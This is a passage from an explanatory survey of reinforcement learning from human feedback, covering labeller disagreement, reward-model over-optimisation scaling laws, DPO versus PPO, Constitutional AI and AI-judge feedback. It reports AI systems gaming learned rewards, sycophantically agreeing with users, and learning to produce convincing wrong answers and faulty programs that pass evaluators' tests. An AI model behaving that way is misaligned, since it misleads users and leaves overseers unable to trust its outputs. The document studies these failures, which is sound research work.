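Like the backflip, all the main language tasks lacked a programmed reward to check results against. During online training in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues measured progress by asking labellers to choose among four texts, two from the original model and two from the current policy. This showed whether labellers increasingly preferred the policy's texts, but not whether those texts were better. The researchers also judged texts themselves, because they knew they would do the task honestly. They were uneasy about publishing these judgements as results, and reported only their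 counts of accurate summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues instead defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They also checked whether the labellers' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from a supervised model and those written by the posters. Because these two sources did not change, a change in how often labellers preferred one to the other probably meant that their standards had shifted. The preference rate stayed roughly constant.

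The new labellers who checked the 2022 models agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original labellers, so the task was at least as clear to the new group.

Each of these checks can reveal some errors. New labellers would expose a model that had learned only the old labellers' quirks, and researchers can notice a shortcut such as rewarding copied sentences. But if a false statement convinces both labellers and researchers, more judgements of the same kind won't reveal it, whereas the score in an Atari game doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

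### Whose preferences does the model learn?

The researchers had already decided that moving to the right mattered most for the Hopper, so they could treat one labeller as mistaken when two disagreed. A request for advice or a joke has no such definition of success, so people can understand two answers equally well and still prefer different ones.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers were paid and had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. The customers who wrote the prompts may also want something different from the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a model that keeps users on its website for as long as possible, which the users might not want. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

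Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a majority's preference, even when the reward model represents the disagreement fairly accurately. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 30% prefer a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry rule gives a score gap of 0.85. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the best policy with β = 0.05 writes the blunt answer about 20 million times as often as the gentle one. Real training stops well short of this best policy, but it also shifts the model towards the blunt answer.

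Pooling preferences can also hide them completely. Suppose three labellers rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry rule gives all three answers the same score, although none of the labellers is indifferent.

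Reinforcement learning theory offers little guidance on whose preferences the reward should represent. Its standard framework, the Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman described in 1957, treats the reward as given. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, does address that question. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites both Bellman's paper and later work on social choice in AI ethics.

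Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the average preference may sometimes be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, for instance, developers might give more weight to labellers from that group. The researchers also propose models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but note that developers would still have to choose which groups to represent, and that such models could affect people outside those groups.

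Later researchers have pursued both ideas. The bibliography of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists a 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues arguing that social choice should guide how developers handle diverse feedback, the PRISM project by Kirk and colleagues on representative and individualised feedback, and a method for learning personal preferences. Personalisation works best for things like tone, where one user's choice has little effect on anyone else, but it can't settle whether a model should help one person write abuse aimed at another.

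## Did optimising the learned reward fail in the same way each time?

Optimising the learned reward failed in different ways. In some cases the reward model gave high scores to behaviour that people would have rejected, usually because the behaviour was unlike anything in the training data. In other cases people approved of the bad behaviour, so even a reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would have scored it highly.

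Errors in the reward model caused the endless volleys in Pong and the garbled style of the most heavily optimised summaries in 2020. The gripper that only appeared to grasp an object fooled the people watching it. The copied sentences in the 2019 summaries were mostly a labelling problem, because labellers chose them. Long summaries arose partly because labellers liked length and partly because the reward model exaggerated that preference.

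### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI studied the reward model's errors separately from people's in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers is expensive because each measurement takes many judgements, so they replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred.

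Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a policy's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

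best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimisation and β the loss that builds up as the policy moves away from its starting point. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of log 10 − 9/10 = 1.4 nats, so d is 1.18. With illustrative best-of-n values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 1.18 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.18) = 0.90. The table adds two larger values of n.

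| Answers to choose from | Divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, choosing from more answers raises the selected answer's proxy score but lowers its gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing data.

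For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again illustrative values, the peak score is 1.8, at d = 4.5 (a divergence of 20 nats). The formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. As with the 2020 summaries, PPO needed more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and it also needed more to over-optimise them. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

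### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that are two points above average on the proxy score will then be, on average, only one point above average on the gold score. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score, but only half as much as the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall.

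Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the ones the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. β fell smoothly as their size increased, while for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

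A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but it did not over-optimise any faster. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Testing only two sizes gives weak evidence about larger policies, and Gao and colleagues warn that a system able to manipulate its reward model deliberately could break the pattern.

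### Later tests of the formulas

Some newer methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. That curve has the shape of the best-of-n formula and contains no logarithm. The results are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that the formula should include a logarithm.

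Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold score. The average gain over the starting policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normally distributed values is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average.

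Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and p is 1%. The logarithm is then 5.3, so the limit is 3.3 standard deviations, and allowing a divergence above 5.3 nats doesn't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence to 6.0 nats and the limit to 3.5 standard deviations. Each doubling of a large dataset therefore adds only about 0.7 nats of useful divergence.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score for each dataset grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. This held even when random errors changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written rather than training policies with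 reinforcement learning, and they have not tested the rule on human labels.

### When people prefer to be agreed with

In all these experiments the gold score is correct by definition, but human labellers can make mistakes, such as favouring answers that agree with the user. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to seek approval this way sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one assistant's accuracy fell by as much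 as 27%.

To see whether human feedback contributed, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used logistic regression to predict from these differences which reply the labeller had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

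Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used for Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction 95% of the time, partly because the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

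People also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors came from failing to recognise persuasive falsehoods rather than from enjoying flattery.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. With best-of-n sampling, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often and was less swayed by their suggested answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

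A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the claim that labellers generally reward flattery. The Meta researchers point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The researchers used the model to grade three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's data, votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, which has labellers in five countries.

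The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column gives the percentage-point difference between those two figures for false claims about morals or relationships.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference on false moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
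| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

People favoured agreeable answers overall, but only slightly in Community Alignment, and often when agreement was appropriate. The results evidently depend a great deal on who the labellers are and what they are asked to judge. Even with good labels, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if most users in the data are right.

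### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning improves a model's answers or only makes them look better. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

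For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

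People approved more of the models' output after the models were trained, but that output was barely more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

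The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. People spent at least as long judging the trained models, so carelessness does not explain the result.

These figures are now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive remains plausible, but Wen and colleagues' percentages do not reliably show how much more misleading ordinary training makes models.

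### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached the public in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

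By 2025, OpenAI was training its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

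The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had faced this difficulty in 2019, when the same pool of labellers both trained and evaluated their summarisers. Users can also like each flattering answer but be worse off over time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

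OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. Its explanation for the sycophancy is its own early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy has persisted since that update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared language models by release date and found that all of them gave users more considerations for their position than against it. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136). Some of the support may have been deserved, so the result doesn't show how often the models' agreement was harmful.

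Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased it by seven percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased it, while long, unrelated analytical text slightly reduced it. Some sycophancy therefore depends on information about the user in an assistant's context, so changing the reward may not remove all of it.

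AI judges can add to the problem. The same researchers trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

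### Correcting the reward model's errors

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, one reward model gives a gold score of 1.8, two give 3.0 and four give 4.3. Each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount, so each extra round of labels adds less than the last. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions and expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short. The best direct evidence that fresh labels help is still the Atari work of 2018, where agents kept exploiting frozen reward models but exploited updated ones only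 briefly.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour considerably.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues both found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, though Eisenstein and colleagues state in their paper's title that ensembles "do not eliminate" it. If every model has learned the same mistake, the models won't disagree, so the ensemble won't detect it.

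### Helping people judge

None of these methods helps when the labels are wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. Giving labellers more time is therefore not enough by itself.

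Researchers can sometimes improve a reward model without new labels. Sharma and colleagues inserted a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This led the Claude 2 reward model to select more truthful replies. Without the exchange, on the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time when choosing among 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. A perfect judge would have picked one only about 25% of the time, in the cases where no truthful reply was available.

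Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative labellers and balancing the data so that it includes enough cases where the user is wrong. Their comparison of datasets makes this plausible, but they did not train a model on rebalanced data to test it.

Developers can also help labellers by giving them a model that criticises the answer, writes test cases for a program or argues the other side in a debate, for example. According to Wen and colleagues, Saunders's team tested its critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but most research on such aids had not done so by 2024. An aid that catches obvious mistakes may still miss those that training has made hard to notice.

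Casper and colleagues distinguish problems that better methods could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones, which require something else. They put the gripper's misleading camera angle in the first group because labellers can be shown more of the scene. They consider people's vulnerability to persuasion fundamental because the reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is good for them. They think developers must either avoid RLHF where this matters or add other safeguards.

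## Which parts were later replaced, in assistants and in robotics?

Since 2022, researchers have replaced almost every part of InstructGPT's training in at least one setting. Some trained language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO. Others replaced human labellers with AI judges or with programs that check whether an answer is correct. Each replacement works for some tasks, and developers still report using human preferences alongside them. In robotics, researchers first reduced the number of comparisons a robot needs, and later applied preference training to policies already trained on large collections of images, text and demonstrations.

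### Training directly on comparisons

PPO training for a language model involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the last two. Their method, DPO, starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. Written with its normalising term, the formula is

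π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer to the prompt x. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) exactly, because even a short answer has far too many possible versions. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

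The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so when a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, both scores contain the same β log Z(x) and it cancels. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is then

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)])

This is the reward model's usual loss, with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. Suppose again that the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that their scores are 0 and 1, and that β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities to the reference model's are −0.16 and 0.84. Both are below the original scores by the missing log Z(x), which is 0.16, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.

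At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and predicts every choice with 50% probability. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow about 22,000-fold before the policy predicts the choice with 73% probability. If both answers have 100 tokens, this requires an average change of about 5% in each token's probability.

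Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) keeps the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry rule and the reference model. It drops the separate reward network, but the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's still acts as a reward score. The policy also no longer generates new answers during training, and this turned out to matter more than removing the reward network.

### When direct training falls behind

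The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models on OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had no more than 6 billion parameters, and PPO may not have performed as well as it could. For dialogue, the researchers used a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt that made it better than a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and no preference training.

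PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings, as Xu, Fu and colleagues showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They gave a 34-billion-parameter model five attempts at each of a set of introductory programming problems. The model solved 38.6% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning, but only 18.0% after training with a basic version of PPO. Rescaling the learning signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's result to 44.4%.

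On harder competition problems, the same researchers found that the PPO model solved 22.4%, the supervised model 15.2%, and the DPO model none. The DPO model often wrote meaningless code. Test cases supplied the reward in these experiments, so the results compare the training algorithms but are not evidence about human judgement.

Xu and colleagues explain the failure with a small example. The reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only comparison in the data favours A over B. The DPO loss depends only on how probable A is relative to B, so a policy that never writes B has the lowest possible loss, even if it writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO with a KL penalty can't learn this policy, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that writes an answer the reference model never writes. Real language models give every answer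 some probability, so the example is extreme, but it shows how DPO can shift a policy towards text that nobody has compared.

DPO works better when the answers being compared resemble what the model already writes. In a safety experiment by the same team, a DPO model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when the team first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the dataset. The team then had the model write new answers, ranked them with a reward model and repeated DPO. After two rounds, 99.7% of its answers were safe, about the same as with PPO, but they were much less helpful than PPO's.

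On ordinary assistant data the difference is smaller. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter models on five datasets with both methods. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks, with a score 2.9 points higher in programming and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The dataset mattered much more. With DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The lowest result came from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, which reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The highest came from a synthetic dataset that rated qualities such as helpfulness separately and then averaged the ratings.

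### The value of fresh answers

PPO and DPO use different formulas, and they also differ in their training data. PPO learns from answers that the current policy has just generated, while DPO normally learns from a fixed set. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these two differences by running DPO on newly generated answers. It sampled several answers to each prompt. For instructions, it paired the answers that an existing reward model rated best and worst. For maths problems, it paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

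Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without a value network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. This works for language because a model can answer the same prompt as often as needed.

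The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The middle column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following judged by GPT-4. The last column gives accuracy on 500 maths problems.

| Training | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO on a fixed set of answers | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, writing model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
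| DPO, writing model updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Training on newly generated answers made a large difference. On maths, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered little, and the answers did not have to come from the latest policy. Updating the model that wrote them only every 100 steps worked just as well, which is consistent with OpenAI's success with batches of comparisons in 2020. The instruction-following scores call for some caution, because a model can learn to suit an AI judge's preferences. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found that offline methods generally perform worse than online ones, and that offline methods improve when their data is close to the starting policy's own output.

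Online DPO saves much less work than the original DPO because it needs a way to rank the new answers. For open-ended instructions, that is again a reward model trained on preferences.

A reward model learns from the same comparisons that could train the policy directly, and it can't add information to them, so it is not obvious why it should help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that training with a reward model and training directly on the comparisons lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. One condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences. To find out why the two routes differ in practice, they trained models on Reddit summaries, using DPO's optimiser for both routes to rule out a difference between algorithms as the explanation.

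Swamy and colleagues found most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a simple rule for recognising good summaries, but not to learn directly how to write them. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well under that simple rule. Swamy and colleagues could not exclude every other explanation, but if they are right, the reward model is useful because evaluating a result is often easier than producing it, as Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018.

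### AI judges in place of labellers

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced the labellers who judged harmfulness with a language model and 16 written principles. In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

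In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provoking prompt. Another model compared the answers using one of the principles and assigned each a probability of being the better one. The researchers then trained a single reward model on the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as before.

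People who chatted with the resulting assistant found it significantly less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback about harm. It almost never evaded a question and usually explained its objections. The test favoured it somewhat, because the evaluators were told to prefer explanations to evasive replies, whereas many of the older human comparisons had rewarded evasion.

The new assistant could also exploit its reward model. After too much training, it answered many provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities it gave were close to 0 or 1, and training on them made the assistant's answers more extreme. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

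The process still relied on human judgement. Researchers wrote the principles, labellers supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and the model that wrote and revised the first answers had itself learned from human feedback. The principles made part of the goal readable, so people could disagree with a particular sentence in a list of 16, whereas they can't easily see what a reward model has learned from a hundred thousand choices.

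Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels directly. For the AI labels, they had a large Google model compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two results, because the order can affect the model's choice. They trained a much smaller model with each kind of label, using REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. The table shows how people judged the results.

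| Test | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the supervised model's summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the supervised model's helpful replies | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

When people compared summaries from a model trained with AI preference labels and one trained with human labels, they chose each model half the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Using both kinds together was no better than using human labels alone.

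Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model. During training, a language model assigned each new answer a probability for every score from 1 to 10, and the average score, weighted by those probabilities, became the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. The language model doesn't need retraining as the policy changes, but it has to run on every answer.

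These tests used summaries and short conversations, on which a capable model already agrees fairly well with people. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes AI feedback as a substitute for the probability that a person would prefer an answer. Any consistent error in the substitute passes into the trained model, and collecting more labels from the same AI judge won't remove it. The review also discusses work on using a small number of careful human labels to correct a large number of AI labels.

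### Checkable answers and rubrics

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned reward entirely. It checks the model's final answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases, and returns 1 or 0. A maths checker has to recognise that 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this approach widely known. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with GRPO on problems of this kind, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model for this training because it found that a policy could exploit one during long reinforcement learning. For the final R1 model, it brought back reward models for general requests, where no rule could check the answer.

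Exact checks have limits even in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues left proofs out of their training problems because matching a final answer can't verify them, and left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right answer. A model learns nothing from a problem if its sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, because no answer is then better than another. A check on the final answer also rewards a correct answer reached by luck as much as one reached by sound reasoning.

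Training on both kinds of reward can help. When the same researchers trained a model on a mix of maths problems and ordinary requests, it did better on average across all tasks than models trained on either kind alone. It also did better on open-ended instructions than the model trained only on the reward model's scores.

A rubric is one option between exact checks and overall preferences. It lists requirements for one prompt, and an AI judge marks the response on each requirement separately. For a question about chest pain, the list might include advising the user to call an ambulance, naming the warning signs and not offering a firm diagnosis. A program adds up the marks to get the reward. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback.

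Rubrics make the standard explicit, but people still have to judge what it should be. Labellers in 2020 disagreed over whether coverage or accuracy matters more in a summary. A rubric would need a weight for each, and whoever chose the weights would settle the disagreement for every model trained with that rubric. An answer can also meet every listed requirement and still be tactless or badly organised. For a joke, a condolence letter or advice on a question where people reasonably disagree, there is no correct answer to check against and often no useful list of requirements to write in advance.

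### What developers say they still do

Several developers say they still use human preferences in training. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rewards from models trained on human feedback, from running code and from correct answers to maths problems. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward for general tasks: fixed rules, an AI judge with a reference answer, and, for requests with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of chosen character traits as training methods. According to OpenAI, the reward for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 also included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

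These statements confirm that human judgements are used, but give little idea of how much they matter. InstructGPT's developers published the number of prompts at each stage, the labellers' backgrounds and the size of the KL penalty. The newer documents generally do not give the number of human comparisons used to train a model, the share of labels that came from AI judges or the weight of each reward. "Human feedback" can mean ratings, corrections or demonstrations as well as comparisons.

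The September 2026 version of Lambert's book, an outside account, divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In Lambert's view, preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in ability. This suggests that developers may now rely on checkable rewards for most of the gains in mathematics and programming, and on human and AI preferences for how an assistant talks and what it refuses. Published methods support this division, but the largest developers have not disclosed enough to confirm it for their models.

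### Fewer comparisons for simulated robots

In 2017, a simulated robot needed hundreds of comparisons, and robotics researchers kept working to reduce that number. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) did so in two ways. The robot first explored without any reward, seeking situations it had rarely seen, so that labellers did not have to compare clips of random twitching. The program also stored all the robot's past experience and rescored it whenever the reward model changed, whereas the 2017 algorithms discarded old experience.

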